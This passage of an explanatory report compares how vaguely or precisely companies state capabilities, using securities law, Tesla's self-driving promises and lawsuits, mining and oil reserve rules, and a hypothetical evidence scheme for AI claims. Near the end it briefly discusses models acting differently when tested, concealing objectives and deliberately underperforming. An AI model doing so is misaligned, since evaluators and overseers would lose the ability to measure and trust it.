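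OpenAI has not yet taken on this liability. It announced in June that it had filed confidentially, which lets SEC staff comment on a draft before the public sees it. It added that a listing "may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company (Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026)). In October, a commentator's newsletter, *AI*, reported that the listing was expected in 2027 (Parekh, 2026). A company that files confidentially has to publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, and Anthropic published its own exactly 15 days before.

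Nobody can sue OpenAI under Section 11 over remarks such as its president's about the "AGI era" until the company publishes a registration statement. Its lawyers will have to decide whether to repeat such remarks in the prospectus and, if so, whether to present them as fact or belief.

### Securities law as a model for capability claims

Securities law has several features that voluntary safety frameworks lack. The statements have a date and named signatories. The banks that sell the shares may have to pay for errors, so they have a reason to question the statements. Buyers can also sue, whereas under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties.

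The threshold for automated research offers some evidence that this matters. Zinner found the November determination in the amended prospectus, but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow AI safety had to learn from a document for investors that the company believed it had passed one of its own most important thresholds. Anthropic may have disclosed this there because leaving it out could have been expensive, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

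The law protects investors, however, so a risk is measured by how much money they could lose. For someone who paid $83 for a share, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everybody is financially the same as a 1 percent chance that Anthropic goes bankrupt, because the expected loss is 83 cents in both cases. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so the victims would bear any losses that Anthropic and its insurers could not pay. And if a dangerous ability made the shares more valuable, buyers would have no loss to sue over, even if the company had described the danger badly.

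Judges also give companies a reason to be vague. Suppose the agent in the earlier example repairs 85 percent of bugs. The company risks a lawsuit if it claims 90 percent, but not if it calls the agent magical, and it usually risks nothing if it omits the success rate. SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to write loose safety frameworks. Investors give companies a reason to be specific, because they may value a product less if its maker won't give figures, and Workado and Nate evidently thought that specific claims would sell. But this pressure works best for favorable results. Few investors will pay more for a company because it has measured how often its models deceive their developers.

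Courts can't easily abolish the puffery defence, since executives would then face lawsuits over vague, optimistic statements. The SEC could instead require AI developers to report certain measurements using a common definition, such as the share of research tasks that models complete without human help. Under Section 11, omitting a required figure can create the same liability as misstating it, so developers could no longer safely leave it out.

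Fear of lawsuits also makes filings longer. A missing warning may cost a company billions, so lawyers add warnings, at almost no cost, until a reader can no longer tell which of them matter. Judges give little weight to generic warnings, and since 2020 the SEC has required a summary of no more than two pages when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's risk section still runs to 93 pages. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, describes such documents as mostly repetitious boilerplate that few people will read, but adds that the important parts still matter.

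## Tesla's dated promises of self-driving cars

Courts rarely punish a company for a wrong forecast, and the carmaker Tesla has made more dated forecasts about an AI capability than most companies. Since 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly and publicly predicted when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. Most of those dates have passed, so people can compare the promises with what happened. Some customers paid in advance, including Thomas LoSavio, who bought Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software package for $3,000 in early 2017 and says he assumed the self-driving software would arrive within a year or two.

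*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), a Northern District of California ruling in LoSavio's lawsuit, quotes most of the early promises below. Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk’s Autopilot Marketing* (2024) is the source for the promise about sleeping. The sources for the two latest promises are 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December shareholder meeting, and Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026).

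| Date promised | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Every new Tesla already has the hardware for "Level 5" autonomy | In 2024 Musk said that people who had bought FSD with an older computer would need a new one |
| End of 2017 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | Tesla had not done it by May 2019 |
| End of 2019 | The same trip, which every FSD customer can then repeat | In 2025 Tesla did not dispute that it had yet to provide this ability |
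| 2020 | Drivers can "go to sleep" in the car | Drivers still had to watch the road |
| February 2026 | Regulators in Europe and China approve FSD | In December Musk hoped for approval in China and across the EU that month |
| April to June 2027 | Customers' cars drive without supervision | Not yet due |

When Musk renewed the cross-country promise in 2019, he said Tesla "could have gamed" the trip the year before. A company can game such a trip by rehearsing the route until its car can complete it. Musk added that every customer would be able to repeat the trip, which made the promise harder to fake and easier to disprove.

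The latest promise is much narrower than the early ones. In October 2016 Musk promised a self-driving trip across a continent within 14 months. In October 2026, with Tesla's latest deadline about eight months away, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, described owners adding their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet. As Lambert points out, a customer's car would then drive itself only where Tesla's Robotaxi service already operates.

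That service is real but small. By December it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. Its fleet had about two dozen cars in August, according to *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026). The cars mostly keep to low-speed routes and stay off highways. *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026) gives Tesla's total as 10 million driverless miles by December. Tesla's October figure was nearly 2 million, so either the fleet grew very quickly or the two totals count different things.

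### Who has to watch the road

Musk's "Level 5" is a term from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver | Varies |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | Limited conditions |
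| 3 | Does all the driving, but may ask the driver to take over | The system, until it asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving and can stop safely without help | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The same as Level 4 | The system | Anywhere a competent person could drive |

The biggest step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the machine takes over watching the road from the driver. The levels work well as an operational definition of who is responsible and where, because two people who read the same manual will usually agree. But they don't set a standard for how well a system must drive, since its level depends on what its maker designed it to do. If the driver is supposed to watch the road, a system that goes 10,000 miles without a mistake is still Level 2. A complete claim would also need a figure such as crashes per million miles.

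New Atlas classes FSD as Level 2, since the driver has to monitor the car and be ready to take control at any time. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests Level 4 or 5, as does a video on Tesla's website in which a voice says the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". But Tesla's written warnings call for "a fully attentive driver". In China, the company now sells the product as "Tesla Assisted Driving", at the same price as before.

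A robotaxi that operates only in certain zones with nobody at the wheel fits Level 4. Tesla uses the name FSD for the software in both its taxis and its customers' cars, so people can easily mistake the taxis' progress for evidence about the cars it sells.

### The shareholders' suit

In Lamontagne v. Tesla, investors alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe the company's self-driving technology was, what it could do and when it would be ready. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, dismissed the suit in September 2024. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm newsletter that also covers the Tesla case, explains how she sorted the statements.

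Martínez-Olguín treated "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as puffery because nobody could verify them objectively. The investors had argued that "superhuman" must at least mean safer than a human, a reasonable reading that she rejected. She found that the safe harbour for forecasts protected the promised dates, because Tesla had added meaningful warnings or the investors had not shown that Musk knew the dates were wrong. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*, she also held that some of the promised dates, such as "aspirationally by the end of the year", were too vague for investors to rely on.

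Other statements were specific enough to check, including Musk's claim that Tesla's safety "bears out in the statistics". The investors lost on these because their evidence of crashes and technical faults came from other dates and didn't contradict what Musk had said.

The investors amended their complaint, lost again and appealed. The Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) upheld the dismissal that December, in a ruling that does not bind later courts. The judges held that the investors had not adequately alleged that any statement was false or that Musk had intended to deceive anyone. They did not rely on puffery or the safe harbour.

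The judges read Musk's statements about safety as claiming that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it, not that the car drives more safely than a person. Tesla still makes claims of this kind. At the December 2026 meeting, it said that cars using its assisted driving have major accidents at one ninth of the average rate on US roads. But that average includes old cars and all kinds of drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the software.

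Musk had also called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges held that this did not imply full autonomy, partly because he had said he still had to intervene. The claim is also very easy to satisfy. A car that needs help at random, once every 20 miles on average, will finish about 78 percent of five-mile trips without help, so the claim is true of it. But that car would almost never complete the roughly 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York unaided. A car with an even chance of doing so would need help only about once every 4,000 miles.

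The judges found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk didn't believe them. Tesla had given California's regulators a more cautious account than Musk gave the public, but it had told them that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his timeline was impossible. The judges also accepted that Musk might have sold shares because he needed cash to buy Twitter. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that they refused to rehear the case.

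### The buyers' suit

LoSavio has had more success challenging a statement about the present. In October 2016 Tesla's website stated that all its cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a safety level substantially greater than a human driver's. The statement was about cameras and computers already in the cars, so unlike a forecast, it was true or false when Tesla made it.

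In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed LoSavio's warranty claims but let him pursue claims for fraud, negligence and violations of California's consumer laws. He could base those claims on the hardware statement or the promised cross-country drive, but not on the video, because the car in it was driving itself, even if poorly.

In August 2025 the judge allowed LoSavio to represent other Californians who had paid for FSD, but only those whom Tesla's arbitration agreement did not bind. The hardware statement had been on the website's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024, so nearly all of these buyers had probably seen it. The cross-country promise, the most specific in the table, failed as a basis for the group's claim because too few buyers could be shown to have read it. Musk had made it only four times, and one of his posts about it drew about 300 responses.

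Tesla pointed to warnings on its website that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval", and to manuals that described the technology as driver assistance. The judge answered that a buyer could believe these warnings and still believe that the car had the necessary hardware. The manuals described what the car could do at the time, whereas the hardware statement was about what it would be able to do later. LoSavio also had evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval of a Level 3 or higher system in California, which weakens any suggestion that California regulators caused the delay.

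The ruling does not establish that Tesla deceived anyone. Another judge or a jury would still have to decide whether the hardware was adequate. The case has been on hold since 5 January 2026 while Tesla appeals (Mealey's, *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). Tesla argues that LoSavio has not shown that the buyers saw the hardware statement. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

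### "Autopilot" and California's licensing case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars, and it used that power to challenge Tesla's product names. It objected to "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its simpler driver-assistance features, and to "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also cited Tesla's advertising, which described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

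The California DMV announced on 16 December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by using the misleading names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The administrative judge who heard the case had written that Tesla followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

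The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

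The DMV compared the names with what the cars could do, and did not have to prove what Musk believed or what investors relied on. Tesla changed its wording within about two months, but buyers got no money back from the DMV's decision.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that Musk made honest forecasts about a hard engineering problem, and that the company warned both investors and drivers. It told investors that the technology was "highly complex" and "evolving" and might take longer than planned.

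Musk may well have been sincere. Someone who watches a system improve quickly can easily underestimate how far it still has to go. If the car in the earlier example needed help half as often each year as the year before, its progress would look impressive, but it would still take almost eight years to get from one intervention every 20 miles to one every 4,000. A rule that punished every missed date would also discourage engineers from giving dates, and the public would then have less to check.

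Sincerity excuses the later promises less than the first. The missed dates in the table were all too early, and a careful forecaster who kept missing that way would allow more time or state the odds, though securities law requires neither. The warnings to drivers are a good answer to anyone who thought an existing Tesla could drive itself, but not to someone like LoSavio, who says he paid for an ability that Tesla promised to add later.

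### Counting subscriptions, robotaxis and robots

Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk in November 2025 of up to 423.7 million shares, in 12 equal portions. To earn each portion, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet a set number out of 12 operational milestones. Eight of the milestones are profit targets, and one is delivering 20 million vehicles, more than half of which Tesla has already delivered. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) defines the other three, which concern automation.

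| Milestone | What Tesla counts | What could pass | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million FSD subscriptions | Paid subscriptions or outright purchases, averaged over three months | A Level 2 system, at any price | 1.7 million paying users |
| 1 million robotaxis | Vehicles offering rides "without a human driver in the vehicle", averaged over three months | Cars that make one short trip a day, or that need frequent help from remote staff | About two dozen in August |
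| 1 million robots | Any AI product "with mobility" that is not a vehicle, once a third party controls it | Robot vacuum cleaners | Deliveries to outside customers expected around the end of 2027 |

Tesla can count all of these easily, and the definitions close some obvious loopholes. For example, free trials don't count as subscriptions, and Tesla can't pay for subscriptions itself. But the definitions set a low technical bar. FSD means any advanced driving system that provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", and the words "or similar" probably cover the product Tesla already sells. Tesla could therefore probably reach this milestone by adding customers, without building a car that drives itself. Rentals are one way to find those customers, and *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026) describes how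 US renters can now try FSD before subscribing.

The robotaxi milestone is the only one that requires cars to work without a driver on board. It is far away, because Tesla would need about 40,000 times as many robotaxis as it had in August. Owners' cars would probably count if they joined the fleet, and cars that people sometimes control remotely might count too. Tesla staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The definition doesn't limit such help or set a safety requirement. Once Tesla reaches a milestone, it stays met even if the company later takes the cars off the road. Musk could earn 11 of the 12 portions without Tesla reaching the robotaxi milestone.

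The award's market-value conditions guard against meeting its other targets on a technicality. The first portion requires an average value of $2 trillion, and on 3 December Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion. Selling a million robot vacuum cleaners would do little to close that gap. But investors also value Tesla for what they expect it to build, so a confident new date for self-driving cars could help raise the share price before the cars exist.

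Tesla's board, or a committee of it, makes the final decision on whether Musk has met a milestone and must decide in good faith. From September 2028 it may also have to decide whether he can be paid without meeting enough of them. If events outside Tesla's control substantially harm its ability to reach one of the three automation milestones, Musk can earn shares on market value alone. The listed examples include wars, natural disasters, and laws or government inaction that restrict FSD, robots or robotaxis. If regulators refused to approve FSD because they thought it unsafe, Musk could argue that the refusal counted as one of these events.

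## How mining and oil companies must report uncertain reserves

Elon Musk could keep announcing dates for self-driving cars because no rule specified what evidence Tesla needed before giving one. Mining and oil companies face such rules. Like an AI model's abilities, underground ore is valuable and uncertain, and the seller knows more about it than the buyer. Regulators in Canada and the United States therefore control which words a company may use for its ore, what evidence each word requires and who is responsible for the estimate.

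### The gold at Busang

The Independent reported that Bre-X, a small Canadian exploration company, told investors in the mid-1990s that its property at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo, contained 71 million ounces of gold. Its shares had once sold for pennies, but at their peak the company had a market value of about C$6 billion.

The claim was precise, since it named a place, a metal and a quantity, but it rested on samples Bre-X had drilled and handled itself. According to CIM MES's *The Bre-X Story* (2021), the fraud came to light when a larger mining company, Freeport-McMoRan, examined Busang as a possible investment and could not reproduce the drilling results.

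Bre-X then hired the consultancy Strathcona Mineral Services to investigate. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses* quotes Strathcona as first thinking it "most unlikely" that anyone had tampered with so many samples. Its staff drilled six new holes beside old ones and guarded the samples. The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X* adds that the staff sawed the cores in half, which leaves rock for repeating the analysis. On 4 May 1997 Strathcona reported that there was virtually no chance of a deposit worth mining. Somebody had added gold to thousands of samples before the laboratories received them.

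Strathcona's drilling cost about $1 million, a small fraction of what investors lost. The firm's first reaction suggests that even an expert who only read Bre-X's data might have believed it.

### Canada's National Instrument 43-101

In 2001, Canadian regulators brought in National Instrument 43-101, a set of disclosure rules for mining companies. North of 60 Mining News (2023) traces the rules to the Bre-X scandal. They cover anything a company says or writes for the public about a mineral project, including on its website.

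The Ontario Securities Commission's current *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023) requires a "qualified person" to prepare, supervise or approve all technical information about an important property. This person must be an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' experience and belong to a professional association that can suspend or expel its members. The company must name them in its written statements and disclose their relationship to the company. The qualified person must sign a certificate for the full technical report stating that, to the best of their knowledge, it omits nothing needed to keep it from misleading readers. They can't disclaim responsibility for their part of the report.

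Several of the rules address weaknesses that Bre-X exploited. A qualified person normally has to visit the property. The company must disclose whether and how a qualified person has verified the data, or explain why nobody has. It must also name the laboratories it used and disclose any ties to them. The first estimate for an important property generally needs an independent qualified person, as does any later estimate that at least doubles the total. Companies with substantial mining revenue are largely exempt from the independence rule.

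These rules might not have stopped Bre-X. A visitor to its Busang site would have seen real drills and rock, and the rules don't require anyone to drill new holes. But a qualified person would have had to check the samples or tell investors that nobody had.

The instrument also restricts selective reporting. Suppose a drill passes through 20 metres of rock, and one metre contains 81 grams of gold per tonne while the other 19 contain 1 gram per tonne. The company must report the rich metre separately, because the average of 5 grams per tonne over 20 metres would suggest a thick, even layer. The company also may not announce the gross value of the metal in a deposit, because that figure ignores the cost of extracting it.

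The Canadian Securities Administrators (2025), the umbrella group of provincial regulators, proposed replacing National Instrument 43-101 with a more streamlined version, but the British Columbia Securities Commission's *43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* still lists the 2023 text as in effect.

### The American categories

The US rules for mining companies are in subpart 1300 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rulebook, and companies have had to follow them since their 2021 financial years. Deloitte's *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Mining Operations* reproduces the rules' definitions.

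| Category | Evidence needed | What it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred resource | Limited: the continuity of the deposit and its grade is more likely than not | Not a reserve, without new evidence |
| Indicated resource | Adequate: continuity is reasonably certain | A probable reserve |
| Measured resource | Conclusive: enough to test and confirm continuity | A proven or probable reserve |
| Probable reserve | A study showing that the company can mine indicated (sometimes measured) resources economically | A proven reserve, if the remaining doubts are resolved |
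| Proven reserve | The same for measured resources, with high confidence | – |

A resource is a deposit with reasonable prospects of economic extraction. A reserve is the part of a resource that a company could mine economically under reasonable assumptions about costs, prices, permits and customers. A rise in the gold price can't turn an inferred resource into a reserve, because the geological evidence for it would still be too weak.

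The other categories depend heavily on the assumed price. Suppose a tonne of rock costs $90 to mine and process, the plant recovers 90 percent of the gold, and the company assumes a price of $100 a gram. Each gram in the rock brings in $90, so rock with 1 gram per tonne breaks even. If the deposit has 10 million tonnes at 2 grams per tonne and another 10 million at 1.2 grams, all of it qualifies, and the reserve contains 32 tonnes of gold. At $75 a gram, the break-even grade rises to 1.33 grams per tonne, so the 1.2-gram rock no longer qualifies and the reserve shrinks to 20 tonnes, even though the deposit is the same. The SEC's model tables therefore include the date and the assumed price in their headings, and the qualified person must justify the price.

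The rules also give certain terms fixed meanings. A company with no reserves can't call itself a "production stage" company, even if it is already mining and selling ore. The cost estimates in a "feasibility study" must be accurate to within about 15 percent.

Under the US federal regulation *Qualified person, technical report summary, and technical studies* (eCFR), a mining company must file a signed and dated summary of the technical report when it first discloses resources or reserves, and again after a material change. Each year it must also compare its estimates with the previous year's and explain any material difference. The date of an estimate is usually the cut-off date for its data. *Dates in technical reports*, guidance from the Canadian mining institute CIM, warns that this may be long before the date of the report.

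The US rules are looser than Canada's about who can sign a report. *SEC Modernizes Mining Disclosure*, a summary by the law firm Davies, notes that the qualified person need not be independent, though the company must disclose whether they are an employee. A consulting firm may also sign without naming the individual who did the work. But an expert who consents to the use of their report in a share offering can be liable to investors for errors in it.

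### "Reasonable certainty" and Shell's missing barrels

An oil company may call reserves "proved" only if the data show with "reasonable certainty" that it can recover them under existing economic and operating conditions. In the early 2000s the SEC's rule did not define "reasonable certainty" numerically, but SEC staff explained that later data should lead to upward revisions much more often than downward ones. For remote fields, the staff also listed evidence of a company's commitment to development, such as signed sales contracts, approved spending and firm timetables.

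The SEC's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* has since added a numerical threshold. A company that estimates reserves using probabilities now needs at least a 90 percent chance of recovering the stated amount or more, according to the definition reproduced by CapEdge, a database of company filings. Outsiders can eventually check such estimates as a group. If a company reports estimates for 20 fields, each with exactly a 90 percent chance of being met, about two fields should fall short. If the fields are independent, six or more would fall short only about 1 percent of the time. But a war or a change in the law could make many fall short together.

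Between January and May 2004, Shell announced that about 23 percent of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002 did not meet the definition. This came to 4.47 billion barrels of oil and gas, with the gas converted into the equivalent amount of oil. The SEC's *In the Matter of Royal Dutch Petroleum Company* (2004) describes how this happened.

Shell's staff followed the company's own guidelines, which were looser than the SEC's rule. In 1998 Shell told them to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the "expectation" volume, which is roughly the average outcome and about as likely to prove too high as too low. American competitors also based their public figures on single best estimates, so the method itself was not absurd. But some of Shell's units skipped the analysis needed to support the higher figures. The change added more than 1.2 billion barrels over four years. Shell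 told investors only that "estimation methods have been refined during 1998".

In 1997, Shell counted more than 550 million barrels in the Gorgon gas field, off the coast of Australia, as proved, although it had no sales contract, firm development plan or final decision to invest. It later learned that none of its partners had counted their gas there as proved. By December 2002 its own staff considered the entry "dodgy", but Shell kept it until 2004. Gorgon began exporting gas in 2016, but Shell's 1997 claim was still wrong because the definition of "proved" required more than the existence of the gas.

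Shell's internal check on its reserves was weak. One retired engineer, working part-time without staff, audited them worldwide and reported to the managers whose figures he was checking. He visited each unit no more than about once every four years, and gave no "unsatisfactory" rating between January 1999 and September 2003.

Shell paid a $120 million penalty in the United States and £17 million in Britain, and agreed to spend $5 million on a compliance programme, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). It settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its chairman and head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request. According to NYU Law, the SEC distributed about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 investors starting in 2010, an average of about $1,350 each.

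The SEC's definition of proved reserves did not stop Shell from overstating its reserves for years, but it later let Shell review them field by field, remove those that did not qualify and publish corrected totals for each year back to 1997. At Gorgon, the SEC could check whether Shell had a contract, without having to prove how much gas was there. Nobody could have corrected a claim to have "world-leading reserves" in this way.

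### Categories of evidence for AI

The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Canadian securities regulators publish report on continuous disclosure reviews* (2026) says that more companies are mentioning AI, and that some make false, misleading or exaggerated claims about how they use it. The same regulators require companies to report ore in fixed categories but let them describe AI abilities in their own words.

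The following categories are a hypothetical adaptation of the mining rules, not an existing standard.

| Category | Evidence needed | What the developer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | The developer's own tests on related tasks | That the model may have the ability, with an equally prominent warning |
| Indicated | Repeated runs on new tasks of the stated kind, with all results reported | That the model has the ability under the stated test conditions |
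| Measured | An outside evaluator gets similar results on tasks the developer hasn't seen | The same, as independently confirmed |
| Proven in use | The version on sale does the work for customers at a stated cost | That customers can rely on it for that work |

As with ore, the last category depends on economics as well as evidence. A model may pass every test and still be useless to a customer if checking its work costs more than doing the job by hand. The same model can also gain or lose an ability when the assumed computing budget changes, just as a mine's reserves can grow or shrink with the assumed gold price. A developer would therefore state the budget beside the result, along with the tools, the number of attempts, the model version and the effective date.

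GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's Semi-Private games would probably count as measured, because an outside organisation ran the test on unpublished games. But the score would count only for those games. Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code would not fit any category until the company gave a figure and explained how it had counted.

A named evaluator would sign the report, disclose who paid for it and accept liability for the parts they prepared. As under Canada's mining rules, the evaluator would have to be independent when a developer first claimed an important ability or claimed that one had at least doubled.

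AI developers could also apply the oil industry's 90 percent test to their capability claims. Suppose a model passes 45 of 50 new tasks. If its true success rate were below about 82 percent, it would have less than a one in ten chance of passing at least 45, so a cautious developer would claim a success rate of 82 percent rather than 90.

Mining rules keep weak evidence out of the reserve figure because investors lose money when a company overstates its ore. When an AI model may have a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, understating it is the worse mistake, so inferred evidence should be enough to trigger safeguards. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of 4.5 percent, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in ten. The evaluator should report 4.5 percent as the upper limit instead of reporting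 zero.

### Where the comparison with ore fails

A model may perform differently when it detects a test, whereas testing rock doesn't change how much gold it contains. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Strathcona could get reliable results at Busang by guarding new samples against tampering, but keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators would also need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

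Models also change much faster than deposits. Canada usually gives a mining company 45 days to file the technical report behind a newly announced estimate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a report filed 45 days after the first release would have described the latest version for only a few weeks. A developer could reuse the old report after a minor update, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor, which is hard because a small change in training can have unexpected effects.

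Strathcona's three laboratories used established chemical methods, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure capability. GPT-6 Astra's score on the same kind of puzzle games, for example, depended heavily on the harness. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because the mining rules don't prescribe a single way to estimate a deposit from its samples. They require the qualified person to state the methods and assumptions and take responsibility for them, which an AI evaluator could do today.

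AI developers would find it harder than mining companies to publish their evidence, because a full account of how a model broke into a computer could help criminals, while a map of a gold deposit mostly helps competitors. Some of the evidence would have to stay with a regulator or an approved reviewer, and the public would have to trust that reader's summary.

AI evaluators also have no professional body that can bar them for careless work. A geologist who signs a false report can lose the membership that qualifies them to sign another. Legislators could make AI evaluators liable before they have such a body, but the potential damages might drive good evaluators away. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, and a nonprofit like METR could not cover even one percent of that if its report proved wrong. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would make the role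 more practical, although a low cap would also give evaluators less reason to be careful.

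## What the cases share, and how precise definitions get gamed

The same questions apply to a claim in a contract, a safety framework, an advertisement or a report on oil reserves. The table sets out the answers for nine claims.

| Claim | Definition | Who decided | Dated? | What followed | Was anyone held to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has reached AGI (never formally declared) | The Charter's wording, later reportedly $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, later an expert panel | No | Microsoft would have lost rights | No, the companies dropped the trigger |
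| Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research | Double the normal rate of progress, on no agreed measure | Anthropic | November 2026 | Planned security and monitoring work | No, though outsiders reviewed its reasoning |
| GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment | High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI | February 2026 | OpenAI released the model | No, a watchdog objected but nobody ruled on it |
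| OpenAI constantly oversees its experiments (as California alleges) | Not stated | OpenAI, now a court | Not stated | California sued | Not so far |
| Llama 4 Maverick rates 1417 on LMArena | Visitors' votes | LMArena | April 2025 | LMArena tightened its rules | Only through bad publicity |
| Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code | None | Anthropic, or a court if buyers sue | By the date of the filing | Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for shares | Not so far |
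| Workado's detector is 98 percent accurate | A percentage, for an unstated mix of texts | Workado, then the FTC | No | An order to have evidence for such claims | Yes, without a fine |
| A Tesla will drive itself across the United States | A named trip | Musk | End of 2017 | Customers paid in advance | Not so far, a buyers' suit is pending |
| Shell has these "proved" reserves | "Reasonable certainty" | Shell, then the SEC | End of 2002 | Penalties of $120 million and £17 million | Yes |

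Only Shell and Workado faced an official sanction. Both had made claims about the present, and an outside authority could compare them with evidence, such as a missing sales contract or an independent accuracy test. Tesla's promise was just as exact, but it was a forecast. Anthropic's threshold includes a formula, but no outsider can overrule the company's reading of it. So outsiders' power to check a claim and penalise the company seems to matter at least as much as precise wording. Nine cases can't show how much it matters, especially as all of them attracted attention, which most vague claims never do.

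Both sanctions were for overstatement, but understating an ability is the mistake that helps a developer whose model is close to a safety threshold.

### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares legal rules and standards by who bears their costs and when. A rule usually costs more to create, because its drafters have to work out in advance what should count. A standard costs more later, because people have to guess what it requires before they act, and a judge has to work it out again for each dispute. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

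Rules therefore pay off when people apply them often. Suppose a precise test for a dangerous ability costs $2 million to design and $50,000 to run on each model. A vague standard costs $200,000 to write, but experts then spend $250,000 arguing over each model. The two cost the same after nine models, and the precise test is cheaper after that. By this reasoning, ARC Prize had good reason to design a fixed scoring method that it applies to dozens of models, while OpenAI and Microsoft had less reason to invest in a definition of AGI that they would use once at most. Rapid progress weakens the case for rules. If the precise test is obsolete after four models, it will have cost $2.2 million, compared with $1.2 million for the vague standard.

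Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can be very simple, like California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, but a simple rule will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A standard can be long, like OpenAI's definition of Critical, which has many conditions but still leaves most of the judgement for later.

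In Kaplow's analysis, an adjudicator applies the standard after the fact. Under a safety framework, the developer applies the standard to itself, and the developer knows things that outsiders don't. If the framework requires "reasonable" safeguards, for example, the developer can say that better ones would have cost too much, and few people could contradict it.

### Contracts that cannot cover everything

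Some future events are too uncertain to define. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that in 1983 he and Sanford Grossman began to ask why one company would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. This question led to the theory for which Hart later shared the Nobel Prize in economics. The theory starts from the fact that no contract can anticipate everything, so, as PBS explains, a contract has to specify who may decide when the parties can't agree.

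The right to decide whether a vague milestone has been met also gives its holder bargaining power. Suppose an investor could spend $6 billion on computers that would create $10 billion of value. If its partner can end the investor's rights by declaring the milestone met, the partner can threaten to do so unless it gets half of that value. The investor would then spend $6 billion to receive $5 billion, so it won't buy the computers, even though buying them would make the two companies $4 billion better off in total.

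Microsoft faced a risk of this kind while OpenAI's board could declare AGI, and the reported profit test reduced it. Because companies can agree on a judge without being able to describe AGI in advance, the theory also helps explain the October 2025 agreement, in which Microsoft and OpenAI changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached but published no test.

### Goodhart's law

A precise measure can also stop working once people use it as a target, a problem described by Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about statistics that the authorities used to control the money supply.

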